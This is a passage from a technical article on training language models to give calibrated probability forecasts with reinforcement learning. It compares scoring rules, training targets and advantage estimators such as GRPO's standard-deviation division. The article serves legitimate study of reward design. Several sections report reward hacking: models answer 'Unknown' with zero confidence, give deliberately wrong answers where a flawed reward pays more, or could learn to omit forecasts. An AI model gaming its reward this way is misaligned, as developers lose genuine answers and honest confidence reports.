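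Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ran into this problem with forecasting questions that have no fixed list of answers, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. They generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles and trained Qwen3-8B on them, with another model checking whether each answer matched the recorded one. They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions drawn from the *Guardian* in July 2025:

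- Accuracy alone, which is the correctness reward.
- What they call the Brier score, which is identical to the RLCR reward.
- The sum of the two, which works out as 2c − (q − c)².

Training on accuracy alone gave a negative score on the RLCR scale, worse than the 0 a model gets by stating zero confidence on every question. Training on the RLCR reward improved both calibration and accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples, compared with about 4% when trained on the sum. Training on the sum also gave the highest accuracy of the three and did at least as well on the RLCR scale as training on the RLCR reward.

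The extra accuracy term makes guessing more worthwhile without changing the best answer or the best confidence. The expected reward of an honest answer becomes p + p², so the 10% guess now earns 0.11 on average instead of 0.01. With 207 questions, an accuracy figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the validation set is too small to detect small differences between the rewards. The change in "Unknown" answers, however, is much too large to be due to chance. Tan and colleagues found no comparable loss with RLCR. On the hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA, RLCR reached 20.3% accuracy, against 21.0% for the correctness reward. It isn't clear why the two results differ.

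Chandak and colleagues used the sum for their final model, OpenForecaster. They also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions, which they scored with the ordinary Brier score because such questions need no correctness term. On 302 later questions, from May to August 2025, the model had a better RLCR score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

### Do models exploit a bad reward?

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to answer wrongly when doing so gets a higher reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards and divided the test questions into easy, medium and hard. The table below gives the accuracy on each group for their modified HotpotQA. Its second column gives the probability of being right below which a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward than an honest attempt.

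| Reward | Wrong answer pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier penalty (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier penalty | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − log penalty | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log penalty | 0.01 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier penalty only | always | 0% | 0% | 0% |

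Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as expected if the model was giving up where it was least likely to be right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Reducing the weight on the log penalty to 0.19 almost eliminated the problem. Clipping the confidence used in the formula to keep it from getting too close to 0 or 1 has a similar effect.

But a bad incentive does not always produce bad behaviour. With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy on the hard problems of one mathematics dataset was 31.9%, against 32.3% for the correctness reward, while on another mathematics dataset it fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the log penalty. In their toy task, the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then predicts the next draw or declines. The log version declined nearly every time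 and had an accuracy of zero, while RLCR, the Brier version, got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log version gave genuine answers, with an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. Damani and colleagues suspect that both the data and the size of the model matter. A developer can't assume that a bad incentive will turn out to be harmless, and the Brier version did better in both tests.

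### Brier or log for a plain forecast

When the model forecasts a fixed event, neither the Brier score nor the log score rewards it for reporting a probability other than its own estimate. They differ in how steeply they penalize extreme forecasts that turn out to be wrong. If the event does not happen, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier loss only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the log loss from 2.3 to 4.6. The log score therefore discourages near-certain forecasts more strongly, but a few very bad forecasts can dominate an update.

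Capping the loss prevents this, but it can make the scoring rule improper. When Levy trained on market prices with a logarithmic reward, he allowed no reward below −5. That cap is harmless when the target is a probability, because the reward for an honest forecast never comes near −5. If the targets were single outcomes, however, someone who thought an event had less than about a 1.8% chance would do better on average by forecasting exactly 0, since the loss could never exceed 5.

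The evidence does not show that the log score causes overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec used it in both their overconfident run and their well-calibrated runs, and all five proper scoring rules improved calibration in the 2026 comparison by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues.

A developer might also want a rule that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes them equally. In the running example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both lower the expected reward by 0.04 compared with the honest 0.7. Tan and colleagues tested a hybrid reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Under the hybrid, a forecast of 0.9 lowers the expected reward by about 0.13 and a forecast of 0.5 by about 0.05. An ideal learner would state 0.7 under either rule, but a model that keeps missing the right value should tend to state too low a probability under the hybrid.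 Their models were generally less overconfident with rewards of this kind. However, the hybrid lowered accuracy on the easier problems of one mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer worse. RLCR had no comparable drop on those problems and was also well calibrated in their tests, so it seems the safer default.

Some forecasts have more than two possible outcomes, which may be ordered. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes models that predict which of eight ranges a program's speed-up will fall into. The Brier score treats the ranges as unrelated categories, so it penalizes probability on a neighbouring range as much as on a distant one. The continuous ranked probability score accounts for the order by penalizing probability on nearby ranges less.

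### Penalties for malformed forecasts

The reward also has to cover responses from which the program cannot extract a number. *GPU Forecasters* and Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe for developers, both describe giving these responses a reward of 0. That is the lowest possible reward if valid forecasts earn 1 − (q − y)², which lies between 0 and 1. If they earn −(q − y)² instead, a perfect forecast scores 0, so the model would learn to write responses without an extractable number.

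Giving a missing forecast a reward of −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, risks teaching a model to omit its forecasts. A model that says 0.9 for events that happen half the time gets an average reward of −0.41, so it could score higher by leaving out the number. The reward of −1 that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues use for missing forecasts avoids this, because no valid forecast can score lower. Chandak and colleagues subtract 1 from the reward when they cannot read the answer or the probability. Damani and colleagues instead add a reward for using the right format, with the same weight as the calibration reward, and their trained models followed the format almost perfectly.

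### A single outcome is a noisy target

Even with a good scoring rule, the outcome of one event is weak evidence about its probability. In the running example, the overconfident forecast of 0.9 gets a higher reward than 0.7 in 70% of updates, although the reward for 0.7 is 0.04 higher on average. The reward for 0.7 minus the reward for 0.9 is −0.08 if the event happens and +0.32 if it does not. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.40 × √0.21, or about 0.18, which is more than four times its mean.

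The same calculation works for any error. If a forecast is off by δ, the average gap in favour of the true probability is δ², and its standard deviation is 2δ√(p(1 − p)). For the average gap to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about

16p(1 − p)/δ²

independent outcomes. That is 84 outcomes for an error of 0.2 and about 1,340 for an error of 0.05. They need not come from the same question, but they must come from questions on which the model makes the same mistake. A general habit of saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 should therefore be fairly easy to correct with a few thousand questions. A mistake that the model makes only about Portuguese elections would be almost impossible to correct from outcomes.

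More rollouts per question do not help with this. Sampling 32 responses instead of 8 compares forecasts better for the outcome that occurred, but all 32 are still scored against that same outcome.

This noise adds variance to the reward but does not bias it towards the wrong forecast, so more data reduces its effect. With the Brier score, replacing the outcome y by the true probability p changes the expected reward by p(1 − p), whatever the forecast. The average update is therefore the same, and outcome noise alone does not systematically push the model towards 0.9. This equivalence can fail if repeated passes over a small dataset let the model learn the particular outcomes, or if the method of turning rewards into updates distorts the sizes of the updates, as dividing rewards by their standard deviation does.

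Training on outcomes can work despite the noise. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-32B on the outcomes of real events improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues also improved calibration this way. But Singh and colleagues report that training failed when they rewarded forecasts of American football games against the final result. They blame the noisy target and damage to the model's reasoning. All the plays in a football game also share one result, which adds to the difficulty.

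### Levy's experiments with chance outcomes

Levy tried to measure directly how much the noise hurts training. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the first, the reward was the negative squared distance from the correct answer. In the second, he treated the answer as a percentage chance and used an outcome of 0 or 100 drawn from it as the target, so a problem with the answer 60 had a target of 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. In the third, he rewarded only the right format, to show what training achieves with no information about the answers.

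After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers got about 75% of its answers exactly right. Training on random outcomes gave an average of about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and training on the format reward alone gave about 67.5%. Levy concludes that the noise was actively harmful in most cases. The gap between true answers and random outcomes is convincing, at about four standard deviations. But random outcomes scored only about one standard deviation below the format reward, so the runs may show that the model failed to learn from the noise, rather than that the noise harmed it.

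The small number of examples also matters because, by the formula above, it takes about 400 outcomes to distinguish a correct forecast of 0.5 from one that is off by 0.1, even if the model makes the same mistake every time. Levy thinks that models can probably learn from sampled outcomes, but that training on true probabilities is faster by orders of magnitude.

Levy had no success with real outcomes either. He trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up forecasting 50% for every question, the opposite of the overconfidence in other experiments. Noise alone does not easily explain this, since even a constant forecast at the base rate would normally do better. In a note of October 2026, Levy adds that he had used GRPO with the standard-deviation division and that this weakens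 his outcome-based results. His experiments therefore show that noisy targets slow learning, but not that outcomes are unusable with a better training method.

### Scoring against an empirical rate

If the trouble with a single outcome is noise, an obvious remedy is to average many outcomes before computing the reward. Singh and colleagues do this for the probability that a team will win an American football game, given the current state of play. Their empirical-rate reward works in three steps:

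1. Group the current game state with comparable states from past games. A simple grouping might use the score difference and the time remaining.
2. Calculate r, the fraction of those past cases in which the team went on to win.
3. Score the forecast q against r instead of the result of the current game. With the Brier score, the reward is −(q − r)².

Suppose teams won 140 of 200 past games from a position like the one in the running example. Then r = 0.7, and the forecast of 0.7 gets a reward of 0 while the forecast of 0.9 gets −0.04, whoever wins tonight. The better forecast therefore gets the higher reward in every update, instead of in 30% of them. *iWinRNFL* uses the same averaging to check forecasts of games that nobody can replay, but here it happens before training. Singh and colleagues call the reward verifiable because a program can compute it from past results, without human labels.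 A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward, and with no gradient applied to the reasoning, was as well calibrated as the betting market.

The rate is still an estimate, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that finite samples leave some noise in it. With a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.09 for a group of 25 games, 0.05 for 100 games and 0.02 for 400. The error in a small group is in one respect worse than outcome noise, which changes from one event to the next, because the group's estimated rate stays the same throughout training. If a group of 25 games happens to have a win rate of 0.8, the model will learn 0.8 instead of the true 0.7.

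Plays from the same game are highly correlated, so a group with 200 plays from 20 games is much closer to 20 observations than to 200. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) uses a simplified simulation of football, in which the true win probability is known at every point, to illustrate how hard it is to recover those probabilities from noisy, correlated play-by-play data.

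Larger groups reduce the noise but introduce a bias, because they mix situations that are not alike. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of position, with win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The group's win rate, about 0.7, is the target for both, so a model that correctly forecasts 0.8 for the stronger position loses 0.01 each time. More data would not remove this penalty. Calibration tests would not reveal it, because the loss is in resolution.

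The developer therefore has to balance the two errors. In this example, giving each kind of position its own group removes a squared error of 0.01 but doubles the variance of the rates. This reduces the total error once the combined group has more than about 20 independent games. However, real groups differ in many ways, and every extra feature divides the games further. Rules and tactics also change over time, which makes older games less comparable.

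The grouping also limits what the model can learn. If the groups ignore injuries, the reward gives the model no credit for adjusting its forecast when the quarterback is injured. At best, the model reproduces the table of past rates. Singh and colleagues found that a tabular estimator had the same Brier score as their trained model, and they attribute the betting market's small remaining advantage to live information about the game.

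Many of the questions people most want forecast have no usable group of past cases. For example, no group gives the probability that a particular person will become prime minister of Ukraine by July. A developer could use the success rate of all nominated prime ministers, only those nominated in wartime, or only those in Ukraine, and each choice would give a different target. The model would then mostly learn the developer's choice of group. Even when the right group is clear, as with elections, it may contain only a handful of cases.

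### Scoring against a market price

A prediction market can supply a target for one-off events. If a contract on the event trades at 70 cents, the developer can use 0.7 as the target without waiting for the outcome. The answer also can't leak into the model's training data, because nobody knows it yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. The price is much less noisy than an outcome, but if it is wrong, the model learns the error.

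A market price can be a useful training target even when it is moderately wrong. If 84 comparable events each have a true probability of 0.7, their observed frequency has a standard error of 0.05. A price that is off by 0.05 is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 84 such events, and a developer rarely has that many for a political question. But errors shared across prices will not average out. If a market overprices dramatic events, a model trained on thousands of its prices will overestimate their probability too.

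Levy got his best results with this target. He used the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and gave the models a short summary of relevant news for each. The reward was the log score averaged over the two possible outcomes, weighted by the market price m:

m log q + (1 − m) log(1 − q)

It is highest when q = m. Over one pass through the questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from −1.66 to −0.42, and the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from −1.00 to −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that he did not train, scored −0.62. The validation questions were the last 128 in the pass, so the models had not seen them before, but these questions did not come from a later period than the training questions.

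These scores measure agreement with the market, not success at predicting events. They also do not show how far the models were from the market, because even a perfect match has a negative score. The best possible score is −0.61 for a price of 0.7 and −0.06 for a price of 0.99. All three sizes of Qwen2.5 stopped improving in about the same range, and Levy thinks the news summaries limited them. In one case, a summary wrongly stated that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down in a way that settled the question, and the model forecast 100% when the market price was below 1%.

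The developer has to collect the price at the same time as the news, or the target will reflect information that the model could not have had. The news must not contain the price, since the model would then learn to copy it. Levy later found the exact price or something close to it in eight of his 1,024 summaries. Four of those eight were in the experiment above, and he calculates that they could have changed the difference between two models by at most 0.04. The trained models' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much larger, at 0.2 to 0.3.

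Active trading is concentrated on popular questions, so market prices are least useful for the less-traded questions where a new forecaster would add the most. A model trained to match prices is also not rewarded for being right when the market is wrong. For a one-off event without an active market, the developer has only the single outcome to train on, and the noise in these outcomes has to average out over many different questions.

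## Choosing the advantage estimator

The advantage estimator converts rollout rewards into the signal used to update the model's weights. Unlike noise in the outcomes, bias in the estimator does not average out with more data, so a model can learn to be overconfident even when it is trained on the Brier or log score.

### Four estimators

Bereket and Leskovec compare four estimators. In the table below, r is the reward of one rollout in a group of rollouts for the same question. The last three columns give the advantage of forecasting 0.9 in the running example, with the Brier reward and a large group.

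| Method | Advantage | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | r − V | +0.22 | −0.58 | −0.02 |
| RLOO | r − average reward of the other rollouts | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| GRPO without division | r − average reward of the group | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| GRPO | (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε) | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

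PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model to predict the reward of a partly written response. V is that prediction, and the figures assume it equals the true average reward of −0.23. RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The ε in GRPO is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

PPO's predicted reward cannot depend on the outcome, which is still unknown when the model writes its response. PPO therefore reinforces both forecasts if the event happens, with an advantage of +0.14 for 0.7 and +0.22 for 0.9, and discourages both if it does not. The other methods compare each rollout with others scored on the same outcome, so the effect of chance in that outcome cancels and the updates are less noisy.

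RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation are almost the same method. In GRPO, a rollout's own reward makes up 1/G of the average in a group of G, so subtracting that average shrinks every expected advantage to (G − 1)/G of its true value. With eight rollouts, the expected update keeps its direction but is seven-eighths as large. RLOO avoids this shrinkage by leaving the rollout's own reward out of the average.

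### How the division favours overconfidence

Standard GRPO is the only method in the table that reinforces the wrong forecast. To see why, write r(q, 1) for the reward of forecast q if the event happens and r(q, 0) if it does not. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same figures if it does not. The true advantage of q is

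A(q) = p[r(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)[r(q, 0) − μ₀]

All rollouts for a question share one outcome, so GRPO divides by σ₁ when the event happens and by σ₀ when it does not. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average GRPO advantage is then approximately

p[r(q, 1) − μ₁]/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)[r(q, 0) − μ₀]/(σ₀ + ε)

If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the division would only change the size of the update. But in the running example σ₁ is 0.04 and σ₀ is 0.16. Both forecasts are well above 50%, so their rewards differ little if the event happens and a lot if it does not. Ignoring ε, the average advantage of 0.9 becomes

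0.7 × 0.04/0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16/0.16 = 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4

The penalty for an overconfident miss was four times the gain from an overconfident hit. The division makes them equal, so misses then count for less only because they are less common.

*AlphaBet* describes this distortion as a change of target. Dividing the probabilities of the two outcomes by their standard deviations gives 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 for "yes" and 0.3/0.16 = 1.875 for "no". Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.90 and 0.10. The normalized update therefore pushes the model in the direction that would be right if the event had a 90% chance.

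The formula is an approximation for large groups. Bereket and Leskovec assume that the standard deviation hardly varies between groups with the same outcome, and they ignore its dependence on the group's mean. *AlphaBet* proves the limit for very large groups without the second simplification and extends the result to questions with more than two possible answers. The problem also occurs in small groups. In the running example, an exact calculation gives an average advantage for 0.9 of about +0.37 with eight rollouts and +0.32 with four.

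Having only two possible forecasts makes the effect starker than usual. Every mixed group then has just one better and one worse reward, so the division removes all information about how far apart they are. With more forecasts, some of it survives. Suppose that the model gives each of five forecasts equally often:

| Forecast | True advantage | Average GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.74 |
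| 0.6 | +0.01 | −0.18 |
| 0.7 | +0.02 | +0.19 |
| 0.8 | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| 0.9 | −0.02 | +0.36 |

GRPO now reinforces the correct forecast too, but it reinforces 0.8 and 0.9 about twice as strongly. The distorted target is 0.84. With groups of two rollouts, the extreme case returns no matter how many forecasts are possible, because dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

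### Why the forecasts keep moving

A target of 0.84 might suggest that training would stop there, but the target moves with the forecasts. When all the forecasts in a group are close to some value q, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is approximately q/(1 − q). The distorted odds are therefore

p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

Under this approximation, GRPO's target odds are the model's current odds multiplied by the true odds of the event. If the event's true probability p is 0.7 and the forecasts cluster around 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and at 0.93 it is about 0.97. The target stays above the forecasts until they reach the top of the scale if p is greater than 0.5, and stays below them if p is less than 0.5. It equals the forecasts only when p is exactly 0.5.

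The ratio is the same for the Brier score, the log score and any other smooth, strictly proper rule, so changing the scoring rule is unlikely to fix the problem. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern in simulated advantages for the log and Brier scores, and suspected that it held for strictly proper rules in general.

With more than two possible answers, the division can have effects other than overconfidence. *AlphaBet* shows that it sharpens the target if more likely answers always have a smaller spread of rewards. Otherwise it can flatten the target or move probability from one answer to another. On yes-or-no questions, the division should push forecasts away from 50%, so it does not readily explain the constant 50% forecasts of Levy's models.

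### Why mathematics hides the problem

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is much less harmful on a mathematics problem. Suppose a model trained with a correctness reward solves a problem in a fraction P of its attempts. The correct answer never changes, so the rewards in any large group have about the same standard deviation, √(P(1 − P)). Dividing by it changes how much the problem counts in training, but training still pushes the model towards the right answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximizes a quantity proportional to arcsin √P, which always rises with P.

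As a side effect, the change in weight makes very easy and very hard problems count for more than medium ones, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The same small gain in success rate counts 2.3 times as much at 5% as at 50%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, avoids this.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division, which it treats as an automatic adjustment of the step size. Without the division, the advantages in the running example shrink from ±1 to ±0.04 or ±0.16. The reward then has less influence relative to other terms in the training loss, such as a penalty for departing from the original model, so a developer may need to reweight those terms. This is a minor drawback for forecasting. Several forecasting systems have dropped the division, and Turtel and colleagues did so specifically to keep the scoring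 rule on its original scale.

A compromise is to divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch of questions, as *REINFORCE++* (2025) proposes. Questions that resolved "yes" and "no" would then share a divisor, which should remove most of the distortion. Bereket and Leskovec did not test this method.

### Two experiments with the same reward

Bereket and Leskovec tested all four estimators with the log score in a simulation. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category a random probability between 0 and 1, and drew a yes-or-no answer for each question. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable weights, one for each combination of a category and a forecast from 0.01 to 0.99. The table produced no reasoning and had no prior knowledge, so neither could cause miscalibration.

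Their other experiment used the gene-suppression task and a real language model, Qwen3-4B. The data came from an experiment that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time. Each prompt named a gene and used 15 marker genes to describe a pattern of cell activity. The model gave a probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing the named gene would strongly affect that pattern. Training went through the data 16 times, with four rollouts per question. The test questions involved genes whose suppression was not in the training data.

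| Method | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: accuracy | Gene task: ECE | Gene task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5, so it hardly changes when 0.7 becomes 0.99, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. GRPO also made the forecasts worse at ranking events. In the simulation, a random "yes" question had a higher forecast than a random "no" question with probability 0.75 for GRPO and 0.82 for the others, counting ties as half. On the gene task, the probabilities were 0.69 and 0.72.

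The gene comparison is a little unfavourable to GRPO. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which was step 180 in each case. They also used step 180 for GRPO, to see what it converged to, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. An earlier GRPO checkpoint would probably have been better calibrated. The simulation does not have this complication.

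The gene task also shows that the division can distort the forecasts even when the event itself is not random. The experiment had already settled every answer, and training repeated the same answers 16 times. The distortion can occur whenever the model cannot work out the answer from the question.

Another possible cause of GRPO's poor calibration was clipping, which limits how far repeated updates on the same rollouts can change the model. In the simulation, Bereket and Leskovec tried one update per set of rollouts, then ten updates with a loose clipping limit and ten with a very tight one. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in all three settings, and no other method's ECE exceeded 0.008. On the gene task, all four methods used clipping and only GRPO was badly calibrated.

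### Real events and agents

*AlphaBet* repeats the comparison on a larger scale, using events from Polymarket and GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The four training runs used either the Brier score or the log score, each with and without the division. Most questions had several possible answers, so the Brier score in these results is a sum over answers and can reach 2. The untrained model scored 0.731.

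| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

With the division, training on a proper scoring rule made the forecasts worse than before training. Most of the damage was to calibration, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The penalty for unusable forecasts could account for about half the gap in the Brier row, because the run with division produced 121 of them out of 3,188 forecasts, compared with 3 in the run without it. The log runs had 10 and 13, so nearly all of the gap between them comes from the probabilities. The significance tests cover variation between questions, not between training runs.

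*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) provides less direct evidence. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on recordings of simulated online shopping, in which the model stated at each step how likely it was to complete the task. In two runs with RLOO, the probability that a step from a successful attempt had higher confidence than a step from a failed one was 0.80 and 0.88. With GRPO, it was 0.61 and 0.68. These figures do not measure calibration, and the reward was based on ranking and spread instead of a proper scoring rule. RLOO also differs only by a constant factor from GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so the gap must come from that division or from some other difference between the runs.

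Hathidara also tried PPO, but the model never learned to state its confidence in a readable format. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward, and this one started untrained, so its early predictions were probably poor. PPO worked well for Bereket and Leskovec, but in their experiments it produced no better calibration than the simpler methods, which don't need a second model. For most forecasting projects, RLOO or GRPO without division by the standard deviation is the easier choice.

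### Checking the estimator on simulated events

A developer can look for this kind of bias before paying for a training run. Bereket and Leskovec did so by calculating the average advantage of each possible forecast on simulated events. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a true probability, such as 0.7, and a distribution of forecasts to stand in for the model.
2. Sample a group of forecasts and draw one outcome for the whole group.
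3. Calculate the rewards and advantages with the same code as in training.
4. Repeat many times, average the advantages in each forecast bin, and compare them with the exact values.

The exact advantage of a forecast is its expected score minus the average expected score over the whole distribution. The developer should compare where the exact and estimated advantages peak, because a constant factor such as (G − 1)/G is harmless. The table of five forecasts above is a small version of this check. In the running example, 10,000 simulated groups are enough to measure the undivided advantage of −0.02 with a standard error of about 0.001.

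Bereket and Leskovec used a true probability of 0.7, the log score and groups of 1,000 forecasts. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, GRPO's advantages were close to the exact ones with or without division. When the forecasts were concentrated around 0.7, the divided version overestimated the advantage of overconfident forecasts, and the error was larger when forecasts were concentrated near 1. The undivided version was accurate in all three cases.

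Standard GRPO would therefore pass a test that used only widely spread forecasts, so the simulated model also needs to produce concentrated forecasts like those that appear later in training. It is just as important that all rollouts in a group share one outcome. If each rollout had its own outcome, every large group would contain both "yes" and "no" rewards and have about the same standard deviation, which would hide the bias.

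### A different problem when answers are right or wrong

Removing the division does not keep a model's confidence reliable if the reward does not depend on that confidence. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a correctness reward and GRPO without division. Accuracy rose, but the models became worse at assigning higher confidence to correct solutions than to wrong ones.

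Wang and colleagues measure a model's confidence in a response by l, the average log probability the model assigns to the response's tokens. They then measure the chance that a correct response has a higher l than a wrong response to the same problem. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They show that GRPO's update, for a pair of responses with rewards R₁ and R₂, follows the gradient of the average of

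(l₁ − l₂)(R₁ − R₂)

If the first response is correct and the second is wrong, this is l₁ − l₂, and training tries to increase it. The push is equally strong whether the correct response is far ahead or still behind. Training can therefore increase the difference by widening the gap in pairs that are already in the right order, without fixing pairs in the wrong order. This proves only that better ranking is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline they observed to overfitting on easy problems, which made both right and wrong responses more confident.

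Their replacement, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), makes the advantage depend on confidence as well as correctness. It minimizes log(1 + exp(−(l₁ − l₂)/τ)) for each pair of a correct response 1 and a wrong response 2, where τ controls how sharply the push changes with the gap. Apart from a constant factor, the strength of the push is

1/(1 + exp((l₁ − l₂)/τ))

With τ = 0.5, the strength is 0.27 when the correct response is ahead by 0.5 and 0.73 when it is behind by 0.5. The advantage of a correct response is the sum of these strengths over all wrong responses in its group. The advantage of a wrong response is the negative of the sum over all correct responses in its group.

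CAPO also leaves some responses out of the update. It drops correct responses to which the original model assigns very low probability, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns very high probability, because their reasoning may be mostly sound. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or fell. Adding the filter to ordinary GRPO did not improve the ranking, so the new advantage was necessary too.

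On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the chance of ranking a correct response above a wrong one was 0.54 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and 0.79 with CAPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.63 and 0.78. CAPO's accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's.

These improvements in ranking do not make the model's confidence a usable probability. CAPO also works only with responses that are right or wrong, and a forecast of 0.7 is neither. Counting the forecast closer to the outcome as correct would bring back the problem with standard GRPO, because 0.9 is closer than 0.7 whenever the event happens.

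## Finding which tokens carry the miscalibration

A model can still end up overconfident after the developer chooses a proper scoring rule and removes the division by the standard deviation. The error may come from the reasoning, from the few tokens that turn the reasoning into a number, or from the model as it was before reinforcement training. Each source needs a different fix, so it helps to locate the error before changing the training method. The tests that take the least compute need only samples from the model before reinforcement training.

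### Variety in the starting forecasts

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples. If the model in the running example said 0.9 every time, all eight rollouts in a group would earn the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and training would never move the forecast to 0.7. The developer should therefore sample many responses to each question and see how much the forecasts vary.

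The probabilities of answer tokens hardly vary. In the 64-response test described earlier, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in nearly every response, and larger models were not reliably better. On commonsense questions, the share of responses above 0.99 was 97.6% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 99.9% for the one with 8 billion. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot fix these probabilities because it has no calibrated responses to reinforce. But their correctness reward ignores confidence, so it would not have favoured calibrated responses even if there had been any.

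Confidence written as a number varies more, but not by much. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses to each mathematics question from three models. The stated confidences clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Training one model, Qwen3-8B, with the RLCR reward lowered its ECE, but it still used only a few values per question and got no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

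Wang and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose that, after a given passage of reasoning, the model states number i with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the expected reward of that number and J the average expected reward. The gradient for the model's internal score for number i, which determines πᵢ, is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

so a number that the model rarely states gets a weak push, however good it is. In the running example, the forecast of 0.7 has an expected reward 0.04 higher than that of 0.9. If the model states each half the time, the push towards 0.7 is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If it states 0.7 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.0004, or 25 times weaker. Only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would then contain a 0.7 at all.

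This calculation takes the reasoning as fixed, but a model can also change its forecast by reasoning differently. The developer should therefore measure how much the forecast varies between passages of reasoning, and how much it varies across repeated samples of the number after the same passage. In the running example, the forecasts have a total variance of 0.01. If each passage determines the number, all of that variance lies between passages, and there are almost no alternative numbers for the answer part of the gradient to reinforce.

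Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, broadens the range of confidences before reinforcement learning starts. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. They sample 50 responses to each question and calculate s, the fraction that are right. Then they replace the confidence in each response with

target = 0.5s + 0.5c

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 70% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.85 and the wrong ones 0.35. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, they draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the new confidence from every response, but learns reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

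The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight on other subjects. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | Ranking, mathematics | Ranking, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
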